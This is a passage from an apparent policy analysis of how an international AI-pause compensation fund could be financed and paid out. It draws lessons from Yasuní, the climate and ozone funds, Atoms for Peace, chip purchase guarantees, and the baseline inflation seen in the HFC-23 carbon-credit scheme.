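The climate funds mostly pay for projects. Ecuador asked to be paid for leaving a valuable resource unused, which is much closer to what an AI pause fund would offer. In 2007 President Rafael Correa offered not to drill the Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini (ITT) oilfields, which lie partly under the Yasuní rainforest reserve. They held about 846 million barrels, roughly a fifth of the country's oil reserves. In return, Correa asked other countries for $3.6 billion over 13 years, half of what Ecuador expected to earn from the oil.

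The UN Development Programme opened a trust fund for the money in August 2010. Contributors would get certificates that Ecuador would have to redeem if it drilled. Three years later, the fund had received about $13 million of the roughly $116 million pledged. The amount received was less than 0.4% of what Correa had asked for. Correa cancelled the offer and said the world had failed Ecuador. He asked the legislature to allow drilling, and oil production began in 2016.

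Donors had reasons to hesitate. Dirk Niebel, Germany's development minister, did not want to set a precedent of paying countries not to do things. Correa's government had also kept a drilling plan the whole time, which made the offer look like a threat. And Ecuador's oil was a tiny part of world supply, so other producers could have pumped more and cancelled much of the climate benefit.

In an August 2023 referendum, 59% of Ecuadorian voters chose to stop the drilling, with no foreign payment on offer. The Constitutional Court gave the government a year to close the wells, which the government said would take more than five.

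An AI fund would get more for its money than Ecuador's donors would have, because nobody could quickly replace the advanced chips that Taiwan stopped making. Niebel's worry about precedent would apply more strongly, though, since many other countries could also ask to be paid for AI work they were not doing. Ecuador could wait for its donors because the oil stayed in the ground, and the country could still sell it when the money did not come. An idle chip factory would lose staff and customers in the meantime, and its equipment would go out of date.

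### Why the money falls short

Donor countries made their climate promises collectively, and the $100 billion goal set no share for any of them, so when the total fell short in 2020, each could blame the others. The climate funds have the same weakness because they raise money mostly through voluntary pledges, and a government that gives nothing breaks no rule. Pledges for the latest four-year budget of the Global Environment Facility, an older environmental fund, came to about $3.9 billion, down from $5.3 billion in the previous round.

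Many pledges also depend on budgets that legislatures approve every year. The United States pledged $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, the largest of the UN climate funds, under President Obama in 2014. It paid $1 billion before Donald Trump took office in 2017, nothing during his first term, and another $1 billion under President Biden. In 2025 Trump cancelled the outstanding $4 billion, which included a second American pledge. A pause fund would depend even more on one country. If the United States stopped paying, the fund would lose between 22% and 72% of its income, depending on the formula.

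Donors that fall behind on their pledges face criticism but no penalty, and the recipients of climate money have little they can withhold. Chip exporters would have more leverage if they could leave the pause agreement and resume sales, but the MIRI draft would prevent that.

Slow accounting makes it even harder to hold anyone responsible. The OECD expects official data on direct public spending in 2025 to be available only in early 2029. By then, several of the governments that made the promises will have left office. A pause fund could avoid this delay by publishing its bank balance every month.

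Assessed contributions, where a formula sets each donor's bill, have a better record. Since 1991, the Multilateral Fund for ozone has collected well over 90% of what donors agreed to contribute, and former Soviet states owe much of the rest. The fund has no real penalty for late payment either, but every donor knows what it owes and can see who has not paid.

That record is partly due to small assessments. Donors agree on the fund's budget before they are billed, and in 2026 they agreed on far less than the experts had recommended. Assessed donors can keep the budget low and then pay it in full, whereas a shortfall in voluntary funding appears as unpaid pledges. Assessment also works less well where the sums are larger or the politics harder, as the American arrears at the UN show.

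### A promised $100 billion after three years

The Loss and Damage Fund's payment record is the most useful guide to how much to discount a promise, because the fund is new, depends on pledges and gives only grants. Donors had paid 55% of their pledges about 28 months after the launch. At the same average pace, they would have paid about 70% three years after the launch.

Applying that rate to a pause fund requires several assumptions:

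- Donors pledge the whole $100 billion on the first day.
- They pay at a steady speed, and none of them cancels.
- A very large fund collects as fast as a small one, which is probably optimistic.
- Interest and inflation are ignored.

The other funds give very different answers on the same assumptions.

| Precedent | Share of pledges paid in | Out of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone fund | Over 90% | More than $90 billion |
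| Loss and Damage Fund, at its average speed | 70% | $70 billion |
| Loss and Damage Fund, if payments stopped after March 2026 | 55% | $55 billion |
| Yasuní trust fund | 11% | $11 billion |

The best single estimate is about $70 billion. If the fund paid out as slowly as the Loss and Damage Fund, whose first $250 million is only 31% of its pledges, exporters would have at most $31 billion after three years. A pause fund could probably pay out faster, since it would replace income and would not have to wait for countries to design projects.

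But exporters would lose money every year, so donors would have to make annual pledges. Suppose they promise $100 billion at the start of each of the first three years. If the money arrived at the same speed, by the end of the third year the fund would have collected 70% of the first pledge, 47% of the second and 23% of the third. In total, it would have received $140 billion of the $300 billion promised, or 47%.

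States that expect this would discount the offer before signing. In the earlier example with three invented states, the exporter and the trailing developer needed $35 billion a year between them, and the payer could afford up to $50 billion. If the two expected to receive only 47% of any promise, the payer would have to promise about $75 billion. Keeping that promise in full would leave the payer worse off than it would be without the pause, so the others would have good reason to doubt it. A deal that all three would have preferred could fail solely because of the payer's reputation.

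### Whether frightened governments pay faster

Supporters of a fund could reply that climate change is slow and mostly hurts other people, while governments that felt directly threatened by AI would pay at once. The 1991 Gulf War is evidence for this. The US Defense Department put the cost of driving Iraq out of Kuwait at about $61 billion. Other governments pledged about $54 billion of that, and nearly all of it had arrived by the spring of 1992, mostly in cash. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, which were in the most danger, paid about $33 billion. Japan paid about $10 billion and Germany more than $6 billion, although neither was under attack. Both raised taxes partly to cover the cost.

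This case closely resembles a pause fund in one respect, because these governments were paying another state for something that made them safer. They paid far more reliably than climate donors do. The United States was also pressing hard for the money, and Japan and Germany depended on it for their defence. If the United States were the largest donor to a pause fund, no other country could put the same pressure on it.

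The Covid-19 pandemic is less encouraging. In 2020 the American government committed more than $10 billion to developing and buying vaccines, mainly for its own population. COVAX, the international programme that supplied poorer countries, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but reached its first billion only in January 2022. It was short of money early on, when rich countries were reserving most of the supply, and Indian export restrictions then delayed it further. Fear made governments spend quickly, but on their own people first. Governments frightened of AI might likewise fund their own network defences or AI programmes before paying Taiwan to stop making chips.

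The fighting in the Gulf War also lasted only about six weeks, and donors had to contribute only once or twice. If an AI accident had just frightened governments into a pause, a fund might collect nearly all of its first year's contributions. But it would need more in the fifth and tenth years, when a successful pause would have made the danger seem more remote and the 70% estimate could look too high.

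## Cash or benefits in kind

Donors to a pause fund could pay partly in kind, with access, technology, goods or guarantees. These benefits can be cheap for the donor. For example, a developer can let another million people use a model it has already trained for little more than the cost of running it. However, some benefits would help the recipient build the systems that the pause forbids.

### Resources, access or profits

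Dennis and Manning divide the benefits a country could receive into three groups: resources for developing AI, such as compute, skilled staff, data and training methods; access to finished systems; and a share of the profits.

Money is the most flexible form of compensation because a government can spend it on whatever it needs most, and may therefore value it above a gift in kind that costs the same. Experience with foreign aid supports this. The OECD has estimated that requiring recipients to buy from the donor's own companies raises the cost of a project by 15 to 30%. Sharing resources most increases both a country's independence and its ability to build dangerous systems.

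Two American proposals from 2024 treat such benefits as a way to win members for an agreement. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) suggests that the United States and its allies commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and keeping AI chips and cloud computing from states that stay out. The shared benefits would compensate members for the cost of the other two commitments. Recipients could choose among subsidised models, help in adapting them, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. O'Keefe warns that a state might accept chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), then leave the agreement and keep them.

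In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Michel Justen adds military protection and a say in decisions about frontier AI. To make shared models safer, Justen suggests that the giver could offer models one to three generations old, limit them to a narrow task such as healthcare, slow them down, or monitor their use and cut it off. But Justen notes that a benefit the giver can easily revoke requires more trust from the receiver. O'Keefe has the opposite worry, that a state that breaks the agreement will keep whatever the giver can't take back.

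Both proposals were written for a world where frontier development continues and produces growing gains to share. Under a strict pause, members would instead share roughly the models that exist today.

Later work has paid more attention to who controls the benefits. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines sharing the economic gains and the technology with limits on dangerous capabilities. Egan (2025) argues in *Global Compute and National Security* that the United States should supply partners with useful applications and computing power below the frontier, partly to reduce their demand for their own frontier data centres. Egan's goal is American leadership, but a pause fund could make the same offer, provided it gave countries more than they can already buy. A 2025 plan would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year without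 joining any pause.

### Comparing the forms

| Benefit | Cost to the giver | Value to the receiver | Can the giver withdraw it? | Does it spread capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | The full amount | The full amount | Future payments only | Little, if chip controls hold |
| Access to existing models | Running costs | Low without internet, skills or local demand | Yes, within hours | Somewhat, through misuse and copying |
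| Computing time | Lost rent, or only electricity if the chips are idle | High for countries with skilled developers | Yes | Yes, if inspectors can't check its use |
| Technology transfer | Low at first, but it creates competitors | High, after some years | No | Yes, especially chipmaking and training methods |
| Purchase guarantee | Guaranteed price minus resale value | Steady orders and jobs | Only by breaking a contract | Only if it covers AI chips |
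| Trade concession | Lost tariffs and more competition at home | Depends on what the receiver exports | Yes, but the receiver can retaliate | No |
| Security guarantee | Little in peacetime, possibly a war later | Very high for a threatened state | Yes, even in a crisis | No, unless it includes AI weapons |

What a donor loses by lending computing time depends on how it would otherwise have used the chips. Suppose it lends 100,000 Nvidia H100s for a year. If it could have rented them out at $2 an hour each, it gives up about $1.75 billion. If they would have sat idle, it pays only for electricity, which comes to about $100 million at 1.4 kilowatts per chip and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The recipient gets the same benefit in both cases.

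The receiver could also use a loan that size to break the pause quickly. At the per-chip speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations in under three hours. The donor should therefore keep the chips in its own inspected data centres and let the receiver use them remotely.

Technology transfer is harder to control, because nobody can take back what engineers have learned. Dennis and Manning doubt that most countries could start making advanced chips anyway, and think packaging chips or running data centres is more realistic. A pause fund would also have reason not to help new countries make advanced chips, because doing so would create more factories for inspectors to watch and take business from Taiwan and South Korea, which the fund would be trying to compensate.

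Access to a model carries a smaller risk of the same kind. Egan points out that developers can use an existing model's answers to train a similar one at a fraction of the original cost, unless the existing model's owner guards against this.

### What Atoms for Peace gave away

Governments have tried sharing a technology to limit its most dangerous use. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations that countries share the peaceful uses of atomic energy under international control. The speech, known as "Atoms for Peace", led to the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. The United States signed agreements with dozens of countries, trained their scientists, and supplied research reactors and enriched uranium to fuel them.

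Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and access to civilian nuclear technology was part of the bargain. Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all members to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. It specifies no amounts and does not oblige any country to sell or finance a particular reactor.

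Developing countries have received useful but modest help, including radiotherapy equipment, better crop varieties, pest control and training. The IAEA pays for much of it from a fund with a target of roughly €100 million a year. Contributions to that fund are voluntary, while members must pay assessed shares of the budget that covers inspections. Article V also promised cheap access to any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, such as digging canals, but the method proved impractical and no country ever received this benefit under the treaty.

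Many members felt they had received less than they were due. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main suppliers restricted exports of the technology for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium, even to countries that had signed the treaty. In 2008 the same suppliers opened civilian nuclear trade to India, which had never signed, so India received much of what members had given up weapons to get. Dennis and Manning note that resentment of the treaty's inequality has grown. O'Keefe adds that some people in poorer countries think the IAEA's programmes have not met their aims.

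Civilian nuclear aid also reached weapons programmes. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States, after promising both countries to use them peacefully. Canada sold a similar reactor to Taiwan, which closed it in 1988 under American pressure after a senior scientist revealed weapons research. In 1990 Iraq began rushing to build a bomb from French and Soviet reactor fuel that was under IAEA inspection, but the Gulf War stopped it.

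Researchers disagree about how common this was. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller found in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons, partly because such programmes attract scrutiny and make sanctions more costly.

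AI chips resemble research reactors, since a country can use the same equipment for permitted and forbidden work. Model weights are harder to control than reactor fuel, because anyone who has them can copy them in minutes and inspectors cannot count the copies. But a fund that shared only existing models would give countries less help with forbidden work than Atoms for Peace did. A reactor can produce material for a bomb, whereas a country with an existing model would still need a great deal of compute to train a better one.

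The treaty's record also suggests that a pause agreement should state specific amounts and fund members' benefits from the same compulsory budget as inspections. Members would need a promise that no state could later get the same benefits without joining.

### Orders for chip exporters

Access to AI models would do little for Taiwan or South Korea, which can already buy it. Exporters would lose customers, and a fund could make up for some of the lost sales with a purchase guarantee, a promise to buy a set quantity of goods at a set price.

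Donors have used a similar method for vaccines. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to top up the price manufacturers were paid for pneumonia vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers received the extra money only for doses they supplied. Those donors were encouraging companies to make something people badly needed, whereas a pause fund would have to find a use for factories that had lost their main market.

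Suppose a chip maker loses $7 billion a year in AI chip sales and saves $2.8 billion in materials, electricity and other running costs, so its income falls by $4.2 billion. Its factory can make processors for phones, cars and network equipment at the same running cost. Customers would pay $4.5 billion for these processors, but the fund guarantees the company $7 billion for them and resells them.

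| $ billion a year | Replace lost revenue | Replace lost income | Guarantee orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company receives | 7.0 | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| Company's running costs | 0 | 0 | −2.8 |
| Company keeps | 7.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Fund gets back from selling chips | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Net cost to the fund | 7.0 | 4.2 | 2.5 |

The guarantee costs $4.5 billion a year less than replacing the lost revenue, which would overpay the company. It costs $1.7 billion a year less than replacing the lost income, because the factory makes goods worth more than they cost to produce. If adapting the factory cost the fund $5 billion, the $1.7 billion saving would take about three years to cover it, so a guarantee makes less sense for a short pause.

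A cash fund could also cut its bill to $2.5 billion by deducting the $1.7 billion the factory could earn from other chips. But the company would then have little reason to look for other work, since every dollar it earned would reduce its compensation by a dollar. Under the guarantee, the company has to deliver chips to be paid, and it keeps its staff and any money it saves by making the chips more cheaply.

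The guarantee costs less than replacing an idle factory's income only if the chips resell for more than the $2.8 billion it costs to make them. If the extra chips flooded the market and sold for only $2 billion, the fund would pay $5 billion, more than it would cost to replace the income. Low prices would also hurt other manufacturers, which might then file claims of their own. Both effects limit how much of Taiwan's estimated loss of $35 billion to $76 billion a year a fund could replace with orders.

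Guaranteeing orders for AI chips would avoid a glut of phone chips, but it would add to the growth in compute, which in Gan's model makes a pause harder to sustain. A fund should therefore buy AI chips only within the agreed production cap. Members could also promise to place a fixed share of those orders with existing exporters instead of moving the work to new factories at home.

Trade concessions could help exporters sell other products. Removing a 10% tariff on $50 billion of imports a year would cost the importing government $5 billion annually, though its consumers would get part of that back in lower prices. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization (WTO), so its exclusion from the UN need not prevent such a deal. Under WTO rules, a country must normally charge all members the same tariff unless it signs a broad free-trade agreement. Even then, a concession may not last. South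 Korea has had a free-trade agreement with the United States since 2012 but still faced new American tariffs in 2025.

Taiwan might value military protection more than either, partly because its chip industry gives other countries a reason to defend it, and a pause would shrink that industry. But a formal American guarantee could drive China out of the pause. Taiwan would have reason to doubt a weaker promise. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory after Russia, the United States and Britain promised in 1994 to respect its borders, and Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. A joint promise by Washington and Beijing not to change Taiwan's status by force during the pause would fit the agreement better, though nothing suggests China would make one.

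### Models and skills for developing countries

Developing countries could gain more from model access, which Scher and colleagues propose offering to members, but its value is easy to overstate. Suppose a developer gives 50 million people a subscription that normally costs $240 a year. It could report a contribution of $12 billion, but if serving each user costs $60, it spends only $3 billion. If the users would have paid an average of $20 each, the gift replaces only $1 billion of cash. A fund should credit the developer with no more than it spends, and should ask recipients whether they would prefer the money.

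Access also depends on other investment. Dennis and Manning report that only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. Training specialists helps little if they then emigrate, and by one count only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. A useful package would therefore include internet connections, local jobs for specialists, and models adapted to local languages and services.

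Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, object that sharing controlled by the United States or China tends to reinforce those countries' power. Dennis and Manning describe two ways this could happen. Once a country's hospitals and tax offices rely on a foreign model, the supplier's government can threaten to cut them off. A powerful government could also restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to relax the restriction as a reward.

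The United States showed in June 2026 how quickly access can end. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government cited national security and ordered the company one afternoon to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos. Anthropic disabled both for every customer that day, although its other models stayed available. The European Commission warned against discriminating between partners, and its vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the episode showed Europe's need for technological sovereignty (Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026)). Two weeks later, the government let some "trusted" American firms use Mythos again (South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026)). Foreign users regained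 access to Fable at the end of the month (Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026)).

A pause led by the United States and China could make dependence worse. A country that loses access to American models can now turn to Chinese ones, but it might have no alternative supplier if the two governments enforced a pause together.

One reply is to run the models locally. ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, considers control over data centres and cloud services largely compatible with international coordination, but not the ambition to train frontier models at home. A pause fund could therefore pay for local data centres that only run existing models. Austria has urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). Hosting alone would not secure access if an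 American company still had to obey a US order to switch the models off.

Giving countries the model weights would solve that problem. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that states in a joint AI project may want the weights as well as remote access. But a country with the weights could remove the model's safeguards or keep the model after leaving the agreement. This objection is much weaker for models whose weights are already public, because helping a country run one would spread little new capability. ORF Middle East, a think tank, reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 cost about a seventh as much as a leading American model in April 2026, and that American evaluators put it about eight months behind the frontier. ORF Middle East adds that users of such a model still can't see how its developer trained it or rule out hidden flaws, so they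 remain dependent in a different way.

Countries could also pool their efforts. Taylor and Tan, in *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, call for expanding a non-profit service that gives people worldwide access to open models. They also want middle powers to build a joint frontier laboratory, as European governments once built Airbus, but a pause would forbid such a laboratory.

For models that remain under foreign control, the agreement could require a supplier to get a ruling from an independent panel before cutting off a member, except in an emergency. Justen suggests that governments place valuable resources with a neutral party and forfeit them if they break a promise. A supplier could deposit enough money to pay for a year of replacement services. The deposit would give hospitals and tax offices time to switch, though a determined government could still withdraw access.

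### Cash for investors

Private investors in data centres would mostly want cash, since they have lenders to repay. A fund could get something in return by renting their idle chips and giving the computing time to developing countries, where universities and public services could use it to run existing models. At 50 cents per chip per hour, renting 100,000 H100s would cost the fund $438 million a year, of which the owners would keep about $340 million after paying for electricity. Owners would accept that price only if the chips were otherwise idle. While compute remains as scarce as it was in 2026, other customers would pay them more.

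## How payment can reward building more

If a fund paid owners to leave chips idle, companies would have a reason to install chips they never expected to use. A carbon market created a similar incentive in the 2000s by paying chemical factories so much to destroy a waste gas that some seem to have produced more of it.

### When the waste was worth more than the product

HCFC-22 is a refrigerant and a raw material for Teflon. Making it also produces HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas. Most factories in rich countries captured and destroyed this by-product voluntarily, while those in developing countries released it into the air.

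The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), set up under the Kyoto Protocol, let projects in developing countries earn credits for reducing emissions. Governments and companies in rich countries bought the credits and counted them towards their climate targets. One credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or an amount of another gas with the same warming effect. The rules treated a tonne of HFC-23 as equal to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

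Wara (2008), in *The CDM*, calculated what a factory could earn by destroying HFC-23. Making a tonne of refrigerant typically produced about 30 kilograms of HFC-23 as a by-product. Destroying it cost about €90 and earned 351 credits (0.03 × 11,700), worth €3,510 at €10 each. The tonne of refrigerant itself sold for about €1,600 in late 2005.

China, where most of the factories were, taxed their credit income at 65%. The table shows what a factory gained from the credits at different prices.

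| Credit price | Credits per tonne of refrigerant | After destruction cost | After destruction cost and Chinese tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1 | €351 | €260 | €30 |
| €5 | €1,755 | €1,670 | €530 |
| €10 | €3,510 | €3,420 | €1,140 |
| €24 | €8,424 | €8,340 | €2,860 |

A factory earned more from the waste than from the refrigerant once credits sold for more than about €4.80 without the tax, or about €14 with it. Prices peaked above €24 in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, although factories that sold their credits in advance got less.

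Factories also had a strong reason not to become cleaner. DuPont had achieved a by-product rate of 1.3% at its American factory, but a factory in the scheme that improved from 3% to that rate would have lost credits worth almost €2,000 per tonne of refrigerant, more than the refrigerant sold for.

Wara estimated that destroying all the HFC-23 from developing countries would cost about $31 million a year, and expected buyers to pay between €250 million and €750 million for it. Even that range may be too low, since 80 million credits a year at €5 to €20 each would cost €400 million to €1.6 billion. When Wara first published the argument, Marketplace's *Greenhouse gas cuts hurt by loophole leak* (2007) quoted the complaint that rich countries' climate money was going "into this one industry".

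The Chinese government shared in the profits through its tax. Wara notes that the government could have required factories to destroy the gas, but such a law would have made them ineligible for credits.

### How the factories responded

Regulators knew about the danger early. In 2004 Schneider and Graichen warned that even credits at $3 each would cut the cost of making the refrigerant by about 60%. The CDM's Executive Board then limited the scheme to factories that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004. It capped the output that could earn credits at each factory's highest annual level in that period. It also capped the by-product rate at 3% or the factory's lowest annual rate, whichever was lower.

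These limits came too late to prevent baseline inflation, in which claimants raise the figures that will determine their payments. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) points out that regulators announced the HFC-23 programme in 2003, so factories could still increase their output in 2004. Wara found that output at participating factories grew by 50% between 2002 and 2004, compared with a forecast of 33% for the industry.

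The CDM Executive Board's November 2010 *Executive summary of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues (AM0001)* reports that 14 of the 19 factories had their highest output in the final year. The panel considered this inconclusive, because demand was rising and some factories had switched from making CFCs.

Evidence from later years is stronger. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it. Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) reached the same conclusion from 163 monitoring reports. Most factories ran at or just above the highest by-product rate that earned credits, although their rates had varied much more before they joined the CDM. Two factories reached their annual credit limit early. Both produced much less HFC-23 per tonne of product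 during the periods when they could not earn credits, and one cut its rate to 1.1%.

Another factory made 15 to 20 tonnes of refrigerant a day until it reached its limit. It then cut production or shut down, and started again on the first day of the next crediting year.

The Board's panel agreed that individual factories had behaved this way but found that others had not. Some might simply have scheduled their annual maintenance for after they reached the limit. The panel also warned that old, inefficient factories might stay open because new ones could not earn credits.

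Munnings and colleagues defend the scheme's effect on the climate. Demand for the refrigerant was growing, so without the scheme factories would probably have released more gas than their fixed baselines allowed for. In the central estimate, 12 factories in China and Mexico received credits for about 5,900 tonnes of HFC-23 that they had not prevented, but they also prevented about the same amount without credit. This result depends heavily on how fast emissions would have grown. With the same perverse incentives but different growth rates, the estimates range from an increase of 118 million to a reduction of 503 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Even if the emissions balanced, buyers paid about forty times the cost of destruction when credits sold for €10.

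Russian factories took part in a separate Kyoto scheme, in which host governments did most of the supervision. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* describes a 2015 study by Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss. The factories produced more waste gas without a matching increase in useful products. At one factory, waste of the insulating gas SF6 rose from 2% of useful output before the scheme to 16.9% under it. Schneider estimated that the factories received 28 to 33 million extra credits, which would have been worth more than €560 million at 2008 prices. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports that three Russian projects removed safeguards from their documents in 2011 and then increased gas production.

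### After the payments stopped

The Board suspended the HFC-23 rules in 2010, according to CDM Watch (2011). In November 2011 it lowered the maximum by-product rate from 3% to 1%, which reduced the number of credits by two-thirds, the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency (2011) reported.

The EU decided in 2011 to ban the use of these credits in its carbon market after April 2013. According to *Don't link carbon markets* (2017), companies rushed to sell their credits before they became worthless because of the long notice, which flooded an already oversupplied market.

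The factories still had incinerators, but much less reason to run them. Munnings and colleagues cite an estimate that the factories could release HFC-23 equivalent to 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if they left the scheme.

The emissions that countries reported roughly matched atmospheric measurements until about 2013, then diverged from them. According to the Ozone Secretariat, measured emissions peaked at 16,900 tonnes in 2018–2019 and were 14,200 tonnes in 2023. The Montreal Protocol's Scientific Assessment Panel found that countries' reports did not account for between 11,400 and 12,800 tonnes of the 2023 total, and that other known sources could not explain the gap.

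The timing suggests that some factories stopped destroying the gas when they were no longer paid for it. But the missing emissions equal about 170 to 190 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, more than the CDM factories were expected to release, so some may come from newer factories.

Years of generous payments did not permanently end HFC-23 emissions. The Kigali Amendment requires countries to destroy the gas "to the extent practicable", but the parties have never defined that phrase, as Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* explains. In November 2026 the parties asked for more scientific analysis and encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

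### How claimants could exploit an AI fund

A company could build a data centre in order to be paid for leaving it idle. This made little sense in 2026, when compute was scarce and easy to rent out, but it could become profitable if demand fell. A data centre that will never run also costs less to build, because it needs little cooling and no large power connection. A fund should therefore pay only for chips with a record of real use.

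Claimants could inflate their plans at even less expense. Just before a pause, a customer might order a huge number of chips under a contract that is cheap to cancel, and the chip maker could then claim the order as a lost sale. Some of Anthropic's compute contracts already include a right to terminate. A fund could count only orders with a large non-refundable deposit.

If the fund paid the same amount for every chip, owners would keep obsolete ones to collect the payments, much as the Clean Development Mechanism gave old refrigerant factories a reason to stay open. They might also buy used chips for a few thousand dollars each and claim payments for them. Paying by computing performance and ending payments once a chip reaches a set age would prevent most of this.

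A government could also announce a frontier programme, hire a few researchers, and then ask for money to cancel it. This would cost far less than training a model. The trailing developer in the earlier three-state example had a real programme to give up, but other states could pretend to have one.

The comparison with HFC-23 has limits. An AI fund that replaced lost income would pay far less than forty times an owner's costs, and chips come from a few factories that inspectors could watch. But the fund would pay out much more in total, so even a small profit on each idle chip could encourage companies to build many more.

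### Cut-off dates

The Multilateral Fund's main defence against late building is to refuse funding for capacity built after a cut-off date. For CFCs and similar chemicals, the date is 25 July 1995. For HCFCs it is 21 September 2007, the day governments agreed to phase them out faster, so capacity built in response to the agreement does not qualify.

The cut-off dates for HFCs are much looser. Governments agreed to limit these chemicals in October 2016 but set the cut-off at January 2020 for most developing countries and January 2024 for a smaller group that includes India and the Gulf states. Many of these countries were still replacing HCFCs with HFCs, so an immediate cut-off would have been hard on them. But the later dates gave manufacturers more than three years, and in some countries more than seven, to install equipment that the fund might later pay to replace.

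Suppose that on 1 January 2028 governments announce talks on an AI pause, which begins two years later. A state has 200,000 chips and can install another 100,000 a year at $40,000 each, including the building. Once the pause begins, the fund pays $10,000 a year for five years for each idle chip, or $50,000 per chip. For simplicity, the example ignores interest and assumes the new chips have no customers.

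| Rule | Chips added | Fund's total cost | Profit on added chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut-off date | 200,000 | $20 billion | $2 billion |
| Cut-off on 1 January 2028 | 0 | $10 billion | 0 |
| Cut-off on 1 July 2028, leaked six months early | 50,000 | $12.5 billion | $0.5 billion |

If the fund has no cut-off date, it spends an extra $10 billion on chips that exist only because of the fund. Inspectors also have twice as many chips to watch, and the state could do much more training if it broke the agreement.

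A leak gives owners time to build, and they could pay suppliers to deliver faster, so the state might add more than 50,000 chips. Negotiators can avoid this by choosing a date that has already passed. If rumours spread before the talks begin, the date should be even earlier, such as the end of the last year with audited company accounts.

Even the possibility of a fund could encourage building. Suppose a new chip would earn $35,000 over its life, so nobody would pay $40,000 to install one. If a buyer expects the fund to pay $50,000 for the chip if there is a pause, installing it breaks even when the chance of a pause is one in three. Governments discussing compensation should therefore say early that it will not cover new capacity.

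If negotiations run long, an early cut-off could leave a state with no compensation. By January 2033, the state would probably have scrapped its original 200,000 chips. If the pause began then, the fund would owe it nothing under the 2028 cut-off, although it might have 500,000 newer chips bought for ordinary business. The state would demand a later cut-off. Moving it to 2033 could cost the fund $25 billion, and owners would learn that they could build first and win compensation later.

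In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, Calel (2011) uses a simple game to show why regulators might give in. A developer first decides whether to build a polluting factory, and the Board then decides whether to pay for cleaning it up. The Board would prefer that the developer did not build. But once the factory exists, refusing to pay means more pollution, so the Board pays. The developer expects this and builds. Repeating the game does not help in this model, because a developer who always builds gets the best result each time.

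A state could seek payment by installing 100,000 chips after the cut-off date and threatening to train a frontier model on them. Members might think $1 billion a year worth paying to avoid the danger. The treaty could make concessions harder by specifying the date and requiring every member's consent to change it. The fund would still need inspectors who could order the chips switched off, because refusing to pay would not stop the state from running them. If the state were outside the agreement, members' ability to refuse would depend on their control of the chip supply and their willingness to use sanctions.

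### Other ways to limit claims

A fund could base payments on audited records from before anyone expected a pause. This would prevent baseline inflation, but records quickly become outdated in a market that grows as fast as AI's. A fund that used 2025 sales for a pause beginning in 2030 could greatly underestimate what an exporter was giving up, and the exporter might refuse to join. Adjusting the records for growth in the world market would help small suppliers, but TSMC makes so many AI chips that its own sales largely determine that growth.

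Paying at cost would have solved most of the HFC-23 problem, because factories needed only about €90 per tonne of refrigerant to destroy the gas. For idle data centres, a fund could similarly pay for storage, security and part of the owner's unrecovered investment. In the example, owners would lose money on new chips if the fund paid less than $8,000 a year for each one. But exporters mainly lose profit, so a payment that covered only their costs might not be enough to make them join.

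Caps limit the fund's total bill, but the refrigerant factories show that claimants may treat a cap as a target. A cap on each state's eligible computing capacity could still remove the reward for building more during long negotiations. The state in the example could claim for the equivalent of the 200,000 chips it had on the cut-off date, and could replace old chips without losing its claim. The fund would pay it $10 billion whether the pause began in 2030 or 2033. However, owners who had expanded for ordinary business would receive nothing for the added capacity.

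The fund could also buy the chips and destroy them, which goes further than the MIRI draft's suggestion that governments buy chips from owners. If chips make up 80% of the $40,000 cost and owners write them off over five years, the 200,000 chips would have at most 60% of their value left when the pause began in 2030. Buying them at that value would cost up to $3.8 billion, compared with $10 billion to keep them idle for five years. The owners could not claim compensation for the same chips again, or use them for training if the payments stopped.

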